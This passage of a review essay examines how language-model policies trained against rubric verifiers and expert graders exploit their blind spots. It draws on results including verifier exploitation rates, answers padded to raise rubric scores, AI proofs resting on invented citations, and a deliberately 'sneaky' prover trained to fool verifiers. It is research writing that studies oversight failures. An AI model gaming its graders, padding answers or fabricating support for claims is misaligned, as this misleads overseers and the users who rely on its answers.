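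| Weak, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medical | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

When the medical policy trained against the weak verifier, the panel judged about two-thirds of what it was learning by the end to be wrong. The weak verifier's score kept rising, while the panel's score levelled off. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters started at about the same exploitation rate in the medical setup, and their rates rose by about the same amount, so greater capability didn't prevent exploitation.

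Training also widened the difference between the verifiers. The weak verifier gave roughly two to four times as many wrong credits as the strong one on the untrained policy's answers, and about seven times as many over the course of training. The ratios don't measure exactly the same thing, but they suggest that testing graders on ordinary answers understates how much a better grader helps.

Results were similar on HealthBench, an outside benchmark that scores medical answers against rubrics written by physicians. The untrained policy scored 0.214. Training against the weak verifier raised the score to 0.293 at step 200, but it then fell to 0.277. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Even the weak verifier improved the policy by this measure, though training too long undid some of the gain.

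A developer without a panel of better models would struggle to know when to stop training, because the weak verifier's score didn't reveal the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside grader. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and calculate how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks while training is working. Under the weak verifier, it stopped shrinking partway through, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The signal tracks how well the policy satisfies the rubric, so it can't detect anything the rubric omits.

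### The same kinds of mistake, in smaller numbers

If better graders displace errors, the strong verifier should have missed a different selection of errors from the weak one. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this by having GPT-5.4 explain each of the 53,447 wrong credits in a sentence, and then sorting the explanations into three groups:

- In 36.0% of cases, a criterion asked for several things and the verifier accepted only some of them, such as two symptoms out of three.
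- In 34.6%, the verifier gave credit for something the answer implied but never stated.
- In 29.4%, it accepted something related but not precise enough, such as a general mention of the right topic.

The proportions were nearly identical for both verifiers and barely changed between the two fields or during training. Unlike the experts in the invented medical example, who improved on only one kind of error, the strong verifier seems to have been better on every kind by about the same factor, so training had no particular kind to favour.

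The exploitation rates support the same conclusion. Under the weak verifier, a growing share of the policy's new credits came from the verifier's mistakes, so errors shifted towards what that grader missed. Switching to a better verifier lowered the exploitation rate and stopped it from rising.

This does not rule out displacement, because the categories describe the logic of a mistake, not its content. GPT-5.4 was instructed not to mention the medical topic. If the weak verifier overlooked a missing warning about chest pain and the strong one overlooked a missing warning about a rare drug interaction, both would count as accepting part of a criterion. A shift from obvious omissions to obscure ones, which displacement predicts, could therefore occur within one category.

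The sorting also covers only the mistakes that the panel caught. Both verifiers and all three panel models are language models trained on much of the same text, and an error they all accept isn't counted. Liu and colleagues showed that this can happen on a large scale, and the judge their policy exploited was the model Mahmoud used as the strong verifier. In their experiment, the policies' scores rose sharply only after about 700 to 1,000 training steps, while Mahmoud's runs lasted fewer than 500. Steps in the two studies aren't directly comparable, and a specific criterion is harder to satisfy with a refusal than a general request for a score. Still, a flat exploitation rate over a short run doesn't show that the rate would stay flat in a longer one.

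A cleaner test would start from a known blind spot. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed in which researchers add chosen biases to a verifier and watch how training exploits them. Researchers could add two biases, then remove one and see whether the policy exploited the other more.

### Correctly applied rubrics that reward worse answers

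In the errors described so far, the verifier credited answers for things they didn't do. A rubric can also fail when the verifier applies it perfectly, because the rubric omits something that matters. To look for this in the medical policy trained against the strong verifier, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare its answers with the untrained model's, once with the rubric and once without. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

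The judges without the rubric rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The content of the rubrics may explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a clear layout, while 8.6% penalized faults. Criteria that required checking whether statements were true made up 3.6%. Rubric writers can fairly easily list what a good answer should contain, but covering every possible fault is almost impossible.

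A policy can score higher on such a rubric by saying more, because each extra statement might satisfy a criterion and usually no criterion penalizes it if it is false. The trained policy's answers grew from about 2,100 characters to about 5,800. It met 42.5% of the presence criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, while the share of fault criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The theory of omitted attributes predicts this kind of trade-off when attributes compete, as coverage and brevity do.

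The new errors were concentrated in what the rubric didn't cover, but they don't seem to have been especially subtle. Answers that met more of the presence criteria contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false was no higher (the correlation was about −0.01). The policy may simply have made more claims and got a similar fraction wrong.

This also affects how to read the 78.4%. The judges without the rubric had instructions to count false claims, to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer, and to rate conciseness. A long answer would lose under these instructions even if each of its claims were as reliable as before. The instructions are reasonable, since a patient who acts on a false claim gets no benefit from the true ones around it. But different instructions might have produced a much smaller gap.

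A better verifier reduced the harm. Overall quality in medicine, judged without the rubric, fell by 2.26 points after training against the weak verifier and by 0.95 after training against the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, concludes from the same study that a better verifier doesn't fix a badly specified rubric. That seems right, but the evidence for the cause is only a correlation, because nobody trained a second policy on the same rubrics with more weight on faults.

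The physicians' rubrics in HealthBench are less lopsided, but they still put 76.1% of their weight on rewarding what an answer includes and only 22.5% on penalizing faults. When judges scored answers to HealthBench questions without a rubric, the medical policy's overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues connect the weaker effects on HealthBench with its better balance. That balance can't explain the smaller fall in quality, because the policy had trained on other rubrics and these judges saw none. A more likely reason is that the answers grew less on these questions, to 1.7 times their original length.

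### What carries over to human experts

The results apply most directly where an expert writes the rubric and a model applies it, which is how developers use much of the expertise they buy. A weak verifier can then misapply good criteria, and the remedy is a better verifier. A more knowledgeable expert would help with faults that the rubric would otherwise omit, but only if she foresaw them when she wrote it.

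An expert who reads the answers herself can reject faults that no criterion covers, as the judges without the rubric could. But we can learn little about her mistakes from the verifiers' mistakes. A verifier that accepts two symptoms when the criterion requires three has made a reading error, which takes hardly any medical knowledge to avoid. A doctor who believes in an outdated dose can read the answer correctly and still accept the wrong dose. The experiment improved how accurately the verifiers read, so it doesn't test what happens when a grader gains knowledge but keeps some false beliefs.

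Mahmoud and colleagues did compare their models with human experts, on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. They used macro-F1, a measure of agreement on both passes and fails in which 100 is perfect:

| Grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak verifier | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| Strong verifier | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |

The strong verifier agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did, so when the panel rejected a credit that the strong verifier had given, it is unclear which of them an expert would have agreed with. Some of the 15–21% may therefore be the panel's own mistakes, although Mahmoud and colleagues describe their exploitation rates as lower bounds because a credit counts as wrong only if the panel is unanimous. The large difference between the weak and strong verifiers is more reliable, because the weak one also agreed less with the experts.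 The answers in this check came from older GPT-4 models, so it doesn't show whether the panel still agrees with experts after a policy has trained against a similar model.

Each combination of verifier and field had only one training run. The difference between a rate of 65% and one of about 20% is unlikely to be due to chance, especially since the pattern appeared in two fields. But the finding that exploitation doesn't grow under a strong verifier comes from only two runs.

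Human experts have sometimes found that training a policy on rubrics improved its output. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, with a frozen copy of the same model as the grader. The grader could use rubrics drawn from published papers, but the policy couldn't see them. Machine-learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans and preferred the trained model's for 70% of the research goals.

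This is nearly the opposite of what Mahmoud's judges found without the rubric, and two features of the training may help explain it. Plans grew much longer in early experiments, so Goel and colleagues set a strict length limit. Their grader also had to check the relevant part of a plan for general faults, such as overlooked flaws or a weak rationale, before it could credit any criterion. The studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of either feature. The experts judged plans that nobody had carried out, so they, like the grader, could have missed flaws that show up only when someone runs the experiment.

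## What expert checking of AI mathematics and benchmark answers has found

The experts who compared research plans couldn't know which plans would work, but mathematicians can usually determine whether a proof is valid, even if other experts have already approved it. During 2026 they checked many AI-written proofs, leaving a record of the errors they caught, including those they caught late, and of what they argued about.

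We can't tell from this record whether training caused any of the errors. Developers have disclosed little about the rewards they use, so outsiders can't say how much expert approval contributed. Nobody has compared the proofs with those of an otherwise identical model trained against weaker graders. Developers also choose what to publish, so a wrong proof that a company releases has often already passed someone's check. This selection leaves the errors that checkers miss even if the model has learned nothing from the checkers, as in the filtering example in the section on theory.

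### Ten unpublished lemmas

In February 2026, 11 mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research, most of them lemmas, which are minor results used to prove a larger theorem. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) explains that they had solved every question, in about five pages or less, but kept the answers encrypted for roughly a week so that models couldn't look them up. This mostly worked, but Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that an archived web page contained a sketch of one proof and that a proof nearly identical to another already existed.

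The organisers gave the problems to the best public models of the time, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, allowing one attempt each. The models produced confident proofs for all ten problems, and two were correct.

OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems from an unreleased model. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* quotes its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that, based on feedback from experts, six of them had a high chance of being correct. One of the six was problem 2, which asks whether a single function can make a certain integral finite and non-zero across a family of cases. By 20 February the company had changed its mind. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) states that the proof now appears incorrect, and credits the organisers' commentary and further analysis by the mathematical community. It doesn't describe the mistake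 or name whoever found it, so we can't tell whether the error was subtle. The reversal suggests that some experts judged a wrong proof favourably, and that others reversed that judgement once the official solution was available.

OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful, asked it to clarify proofs after expert feedback and, for some problems, picked the best of a few attempts. Picking the best attempt is small-scale best-of-n sampling with people as the graders, so they could select a wrong proof that looked right to them.

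Google's system, Aletheia, seemed to solve six problems, though experts disagreed about one of the proofs. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that the first round was hard to judge because the models would cite published results as stronger than they were, or make a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. Abouzaid said that no human who knew what all the words meant would make some of these mistakes.

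His remark suggests a way that expertise could lead referees to miss errors. Among human authors, fluent use of difficult terminology is decent evidence of competence, so experienced referees learn not to recheck the basics of a paper that has it. AI-written proofs can be fluent without that competence. Novices wouldn't have learned to skip the basics, so this habit could plausibly cause blind spots specific to experts, but nobody tested this by giving these proofs to novices.

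### Thirty referees and 39 solutions

The organisers ran the tests for the second batch themselves in June 2026. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems, each with an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages. Four AI systems had 24 hours and no human help. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt, and three academic teams entered harnesses, programs that call public models many times and typically have them check one another's work.

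The organisers replaced the systems' names with those of random animals and assigned each solution to two or three specialists from a pool of 30. The referees met at Harvard and rated each solution "essentially flawless", "minor revisions", "major revisions" or "reject". Only the first two counted as passes. To separate minor from major errors, referees asked themselves whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix the gap without anyone reviewing the fix. An editorial board then combined the reports into a single verdict for each solution.

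| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil has only nine verdicts because it lost one problem to a technical fault, and faults also disrupted Momus's run. Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed, covering seven of the ten problems.

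In at least eight of the 22 failures, something essential rested on a citation that didn't support it. ChatGPT's answer to problem 4 quoted a theorem that amounted to the statement it had to prove, and attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by the mathematician who set the problem. All three referees noticed that the paper contains no such theorem.

The error in ChatGPT's answer to problem 5, on a randomly disturbed heat equation, was harder to spot. The answer cited a result as holding everywhere, but the result holds only *almost* everywhere, meaning there may be exceptions on a negligible set. The answer therefore skipped the main difficulty, which was ruling out those exceptions. Abouzaid and colleagues comment that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate. All three referees rejected the proof.

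This is good evidence for expert grading. These referees checked citations, while the NASA scientists who judged answers about their own papers mostly didn't. The referees probably did so because a proof fails if a theorem it cites doesn't exist. They were also clearly told to put correctness first.

The referees also noticed that many solutions worked through routine steps in meticulous detail but hurried past the hardest one, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments". Training against graders who reward visible thoroughness could produce this pattern, but so could a simple inability to do the hardest step. Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team told Nature that the systems lacked one critical idea on some unsolved problems (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). A model without that idea can still write out the routine steps. OpenAI's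 prompt may have made matters worse by instructing ChatGPT not to "return until a complete proof is achieved", which leaves little room for an honest partial answer.

The benchmark has no check beyond the referees, so the results show many errors that experts catch but can't show how many they miss.

### What the referees argued about

Most of the reported disagreements were about how serious a flaw was. One referee called ProofCouncil's answer to problem 1 essentially flawless, while another wanted minor revisions because some passages were hard to understand. The referees all asked for major revisions to ChatGPT's answer to problem 10, but one was close to rejecting it.

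ProofCouncil's answer to problem 8 divided the referees more deeply. The problem concerns matroids, abstract structures that generalise the idea of independence in geometry and algebra. The proof cited two sources for a supposedly known fact that it relied on at a crucial point. One source proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees concluded that the fact isn't in the literature, though they thought it was probably true. They spent a long time working out how somebody might prove it, then debated whether to reject the proof or ask for major revisions.

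A busier expert might have let this step through because it agreed with her intuition, much as a doctor might approve an outdated dose that she remembers. If experts ask for less proof of things they already believe, training against them would favour unproved claims that sound right to specialists. Many of those claims would be true, but a specialist's intuition would be least helpful in spotting the false ones. The second batch doesn't show this happening, since the referees caught the gap.

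### A sign error in 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by another unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the manuscripts address 372 of about 4,000 problems OpenAI gave the model. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. About 42% come with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. As of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the statements in Lean matched the original problems.

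OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of one sign error, according to Retraction Watch's research-integrity news round-up *‘Give this paper a good review’*. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI revised 14 more, with changes that ranged from repairing proofs and correcting statements to fixing an obsolete citation.

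It is unclear who found the sign error. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, cites Retraction Watch in reporting that OpenAI identified the error and then withdrew the papers, but Retraction Watch's account of the withdrawal doesn't say who found it. Infobae, an Argentine news site, repeats a magazine report that experts detected the error and the withdrawals followed. That version is more specific, but it is second-hand, and the experts could have worked for OpenAI. Leech and colleagues still counted three withdrawals and 14 repairs on 10 October.

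A sign error requires no deep misunderstanding, and anyone patient enough to redo every line might find one. It is therefore the kind of mundane error that experts in particular might miss. But there is no public evidence that any expert read this manuscript closely before its release, so this error does not show that experts miss such mistakes.

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, which is a poor estimate of the true error rate because people had had about a day to look for errors. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he suspects more will turn up. According to Infobae, Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable but worries about the proofs that no computer has checked. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed on. If OpenAI released the rejected attempts along with the successful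 ones, mathematicians could see which kinds of error the model makes and which kinds get through the company's checks.

### Proofs that are hard to read

Some proofs go unchecked because readers can't follow them. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of OpenAI's manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University described a colleague who couldn't understand the manuscript on a favourite problem. In First Proof's second batch, a referee said that only a limited number of experts could understand one answer to problem 10, and that such an expert would need two days to a week to fix it.

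A referee who misses a subtle error approves the proof with confidence, but one who can't follow the argument can't reach a verdict. The effect on training then depends on how the developer scores her uncertainty. If "I can't tell" counts as a rejection, training discourages obscure writing. If she gives difficult proofs the benefit of the doubt, errors in obscure proofs go unpenalized, and a policy could drift towards obscure writing, as the programming policy in Wen and colleagues' experiment drifted towards tangled code.

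Clear writing isn't a reliable sign of correctness either. ChatGPT's answer to problem 8 was generally clear but left out its most important step. The UCLA system's answer to problem 6 was correct, though one referee found it difficult to check line by line because its technical arguments were so interleaved.

Under the second batch's rules, a correct and comprehensible proof couldn't receive a grade below "minor revisions", however poor its exposition. That makes sense for measuring whether a system can prove theorems. But a training reward based on passing would not favor clearer writing once a policy's proofs were comprehensible enough to pass.

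### When the expert's answer is wrong

Many benchmarks avoid the cost of referees by having experts supply answers in advance and using a program to compare the AI's answers with them. FrontierMath contains several hundred expert-level problems, each with a number or a symbolic expression as its answer. Abouzaid and colleagues point out that this format suits reinforcement learning as well as automatic grading. But if an expert's answer is wrong, the program will grade every response to that problem against the wrong answer.

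In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of its FrontierMath benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Experts had prepared the set with care, and it was supposed to be a standard for others. Still, a high error rate isn't shocking for problems that take specialists hours or days.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks that people had screened for quality, and it grades each solution by running tests. In a February 2026 audit, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 tasks are 16% of the whole benchmark. The rate is probably lower among the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI chose suspicious ones to audit.

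If a developer rewarded a model for matching an expert's wrong answer, training would reinforce the mistake. Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 60% of the time, gives the expert's wrong answer 2% of the time and gives other wrong answers 38% of the time. The expert's answer gets a reward of 1 and every other answer gets 0. Under the formula from the section on theory, with β = 0.2, training would raise the expert's wrong answer from 2% to about 75% of the policy's answers and lower the correct answer from 60% to about 15%.

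A policy can learn an expert's mistake only if it sometimes makes the same mistake itself. If the expert mistyped a 40-digit number, the policy will never produce that number, so every answer scores zero, none beats the group's average, and the question only wastes computing time. The harmful mistakes are the natural ones, such as overlooking a special case that most people overlook, because a policy can make them through similar reasoning. They are also more likely to recur across questions, so the policy could learn the faulty reasoning and not just one wrong number.

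Flawed tests reward something slightly different from solving the task. For example, a programming task might ask for a function without specifying its name, while its test accepts only the name the original programmer used. A correct program then passes only if the model guesses or remembers that name, so training would favour guessing the programmer's habits. Models could well remember such names, because OpenAI's audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

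Neither audit shows that any model learned to reproduce experts' mistakes. They examined the questions and tests, and models may not have been trained on the benchmarks. Ye and colleagues' experiment with clinical labels is still better evidence that using wrong answers as rewards reduces accuracy. With Epoch's corrections, a developer could test directly whether a model learns experts' mistakes by training one copy on the original answers and another on the corrected ones, then looking for the old mistakes on similar questions that neither copy had seen.

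### Whether the remaining errors are subtler

The February and June batches can't show whether AI errors have become harder to find, as mathematicians often say, because they used different problems and the first had no formal grading. Mathematicians were already complaining about buried mistakes in February, when public models solved two problems out of ten. Even in June, one rejected solution contained two false inequalities within its first page, and two others were attempts to prove the opposite of the truth.

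AI's mathematical ability has clearly risen. For the third batch of problems, in October, the human proofs could be up to 12 pages long. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems when tested directly, and that ProofCouncil, now using Astra as a base model, solved nine. The writing lagged behind, however. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions got a negative average score for exposition. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) explains that the referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a single grade no longer hid bad writing in a correct proof.

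Greater ability alone would leave mostly subtle errors. Suppose a model makes 40 blatant errors and 10 subtle ones in 100 proofs. Its successor avoids 90% of the blatant errors but only half of the subtle ones, because what makes an error hard for people to notice often makes it hard for a model to avoid. The successor makes 4 blatant errors and 5 subtle ones. The number of subtle errors has halved, but their share of all errors has risen from 20% to 56%. A referee who mostly examines failures will feel that the model has become more devious, even if expert approval played no part in its training.

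Two entries in the second batch provide a small natural experiment on this point. ProofCouncil relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI also entered on its own, so the two systems had largely the same training. Both failed on problems 4, 8 and 10. On problem 8, OpenAI's entry covered the crucial step with a vague paragraph, while ProofCouncil's gap was the probably true "fact" that the referees spent so long on. ProofCouncil's error was subtler, but extra computation and cross-checking between models are enough to explain the difference, without any further training against graders.

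Problem 4 showed the opposite pattern. ChatGPT invented the theorem it needed, whereas ProofCouncil, the more elaborate system, made some progress and stated clearly that it hadn't proved the main result. On problem 10, the experts asked for major revisions to both systems' answers. Three problems are too few to support a general rule, but they show that better performance doesn't always make the remaining failures harder to see.

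Models' greater ability and selective publication can together explain everything in the mathematical record so far, though training may also have moved errors to where experts miss them. To detect this effect, researchers would need two models that solve equally many problems, one trained on experts' approval and the other on computer-checked proofs. Referees would then grade a mixture of wrong proofs from both without knowing which model wrote each one. If they approved more of the wrong proofs from the expert-trained model, the difference couldn't be due to ability.

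## Experiments that change how experts grade

Developers can try to reduce a grader's blind spots by training the grader on errors that fool it, giving the expert an assistant, asking for new verdicts while training continues, rewriting the criteria or adding a second grader. Researchers have tried all of these, often with models as the graders. Some tested these changes only on a fixed set of answers, which can show whether graders catch more errors but not what a policy would do if it trained against them.

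### Training a grader on convincing mistakes

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, had a model write wrong solutions on purpose and taught a grader to reject them. They worked at OpenAI, with grade-school maths problems whose answers were known. A large model called the prover wrote solutions, and a much smaller verifier scored them. An instruction told the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. Training went in rounds:

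1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the starting prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover trained against this verifier. In the helpful role it earned most for correct solutions with high scores, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions with high scores.
3. The new solutions joined the verifier's examples, and both models began the next round from their original weights.

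The verifier became harder to fool in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues trained new attackers against the verifier from each round, and attackers facing later versions needed more training steps to find a weakness. Larger verifiers were generally more robust, but one as large as the prover didn't improve from round to round, perhaps because a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a model like itself.

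People then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the prover was trained only to get the right final answer, its solutions grew long and eventually unintelligible, and the judges' accuracy fell. With the helpful prover, the judges' accuracy rose over the rounds and ended about where it had been for the starting model, although the prover now solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the prover trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

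The sneaky solutions are more relevant to displacement. Early ones often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones tended to have a single flaw in otherwise sound working, such as a sentence wrongly translated into an equation. The judges still labelled a fairly high share of these correctly, but their accuracy declined over the rounds. That result comes from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws. So as the grader improved, the errors that still fooled it also became harder for people to see. But the sneaky prover had to be wrong to earn its reward, unlike an ordinary policy. The experiment therefore shows what the surviving errors look like when a model searches for them, but gives little evidence of how many an ordinary policy would make.

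The method also depends on an answer key. The verifier could learn from a persuasive wrong solution because a program had already checked the final answer against the correct one. If the labels come instead from an expert who believes an outdated drug dose is right, a persuasive answer recommending that dose enters the training data as correct. The loop can therefore catch errors that somebody can identify by other means, such as a later test result, but not errors that only a better-informed expert would recognise. A similar loop of attack and repair appeared in rubric writing in 2026, with a model's judgement in place of the answer key.

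### Giving the expert a critic

An AI assistant can also point out errors to the expert before she decides. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model, CriticGPT, to write critiques of code. To get errors that were known but hard to find, they had contractors insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each one. They asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of each altered program, and the researchers trained CriticGPT using a reward model that predicted these rankings.

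On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' misses mainly to shorter reviews, followed by unfamiliarity with particular libraries and then the difficulty of the bugs. An AI critic can plausibly help experts with checks they skip and facts they don't know.

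They also ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. When the critic flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases substantially lowered the rating because of the problem. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a "flawless" answer a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The comparison probably overstates the critic's benefit, because the answers it flagged may have been worse than average. Even so, human graders had missed these errors when giving ratings that fed into a reward.

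The critic also invented bugs. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones. People who edited the critic's draft invented fewer bugs than the critic alone but more than people working without it. McAleese and colleagues built a search that scores 28 candidate critiques and adds an adjustable bonus for each passage a critique flags, so a developer can choose how cautious the critic should be. They don't know which setting would produce the best policy.

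A critic's false alarms matter to the extent that they narrow the gap in approval between right and wrong answers. The invented medical example from the section on theory gives a rough illustration. In that example, experts approved correct answers at a rate of 0.9 and missed errors at 0.8, and training with β = 0.2 left about 4 correct answers for every missed error. Suppose a critic lowers approval of the missed errors to 0.5, while its false alarms lower approval of correct answers to 0.8. The ratio improves to about 11 to 1. If false alarms instead lowered approval of correct answers to 0.55, the ratio would be about 3 to 1, worse than with no critic.

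Nobody tested this by training a policy on the assisted verdicts, which would have been expensive. McAleese and colleagues warn that a critic might remove some human biases and introduce consistent new ones. If the critic regularly flagged an unusual but correct coding pattern, and contractors deferred to it, a policy would learn to avoid that pattern. CriticGPT also started from the same checkpoint as the ChatGPT models in the study, so a falsehood learned in pre-training could lead one model to make an error and the other to overlook it. Newer critics should find more bugs than those of 2024, but a critic from the same family as the policy would still have this problem.

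### Putting two advocates before a judge

Debate adds an opponent who has a reason to object when a critic is wrong. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), two debaters argued for different answers to a question about a story, using information the judge lacked. In the comparison condition, consultancy, the judge heard one adviser, who argued for the correct answer only half the time. Judges were more accurate with debate and needed less information to decide. When humans argued instead of less skilled AIs, debate worked better and consultancy worked worse.

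That last result matters for training because a policy rewarded for persuading a single grader is in much the same position as the consultant. If greater skill makes a consultant more misleading, further training could do the same to the policy. When a policy tries to mislead the grader in a debate, its opponent can gain by exposing the trick. For example, an expert who wouldn't think to look up a familiar drug dose might do so if a debater quoted the new guideline.

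The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* lacked information rather than ability, since anyone who had read the story could have answered, whereas an expert with a blind spot may have all the material in front of her. Kirchner and colleagues mention this difference when explaining why they chose maths problems, and they cite an earlier study by Parrish and colleagues in which debate didn't make time-limited judges more accurate. They also cite Khan and colleagues, who trained models purely to persuade and found that their debates helped non-expert judges, so debate has had some testing under optimization.

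*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) comes closer to testing false beliefs. Its participants, recruited online, held either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and judged factual claims in 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. Debate led to more accurate judgements in both groups, but its benefits were clearest among people with mainstream views. When those people stayed wrong, their confidence rose by 20.0% after consultancy and by 9.9% after debate. The sceptics' beliefs changed in similar ways after debate and consultancy.

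These judges were members of the public, and an expert may respond better to evidence in her own field. Still, the expert with the outdated dose is more like the sceptics than the mainstream group, because she starts with a mistaken belief. Debate may therefore help least with errors that the expert already believes, and it can't help if both debaters share her belief. Neither study trained a policy on the judges' verdicts.

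### Fresh expert feedback during training

Critics and debates still take up scarce expert time. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, asked how much a small number of expert reviews could achieve if given while the policy was training. A strong model stood in for the expert. Claude Opus 4.1 reviewed short stories by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed plans for AI safety experiments by Claude Haiku 4.5. A weaker, cheaper grader based on the policy's own model supplied the reward.

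Against this cheap grader alone, the expert's scores rose at first and began to fall within a few hundred steps. Ye and Benton tried two repairs. One put the expert's feedback into the grader's instructions, either as a rubric or as worked examples. The other retrained the grader on the expert's written reviews, then paused every few hundred steps to collect reviews of the policy's latest work and retrained it again. They measured success as a share of the improvement that came from training directly on the expert's scores:

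| Source of the reward | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap grader, stopped at its best point | 8% | 39% |
| Feedback in the grader's instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert reviews | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Grader retrained on a smaller set of reviews | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Grader retrained on a larger set | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

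The expert's written comments mattered more than the numerical scores. When a grader was trained only on the expert's scores for stories, the policy learned to exploit it within 200 steps of every update, even though the grader had as much data as the best version. With the same amount of data, a grader trained only on the comments did as well as one trained on both. One explanation is that many surface cues will fit a set of scores, while a comment about a flat ending rules most of them out. Timing also mattered, since Ye and Benton found the damage difficult to undo once a policy had learned to exploit the grader.

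This method was tested under continued training, and it brings back errors that the expert would catch but the cheap grader doesn't. It doesn't correct the expert's mistakes. Success was measured by the expert's scores, so a flaw that Opus overlooked in a research plan would not have lowered the result.

The evidence comes from two tasks, with one or two runs per method. Even the version that needs fewer reviews would also take a lot of human experts' time, since it began with 3,000 reviews and added 1,500 at each update. If a research plan took half an hour to review, the first batch alone would take 1,500 hours, nearly seven times as long as the experts spent comparing plans for Goel and colleagues.

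### Stopping easy criteria from making up for a critical one

When experts write rubrics instead of reading answers, a developer can change how the criteria are combined into a score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that the usual weighted sum is a weakness, because an answer that misses the decisive point can recover the lost credit by including easier ones. The hypothetical fever rubric gave 5 points for listing warning signs, 3 for asking the child's age and 4 for not recommending aspirin. An answer that meets the last two criteria but never mentions the warning signs scores 7/12, or 0.58.

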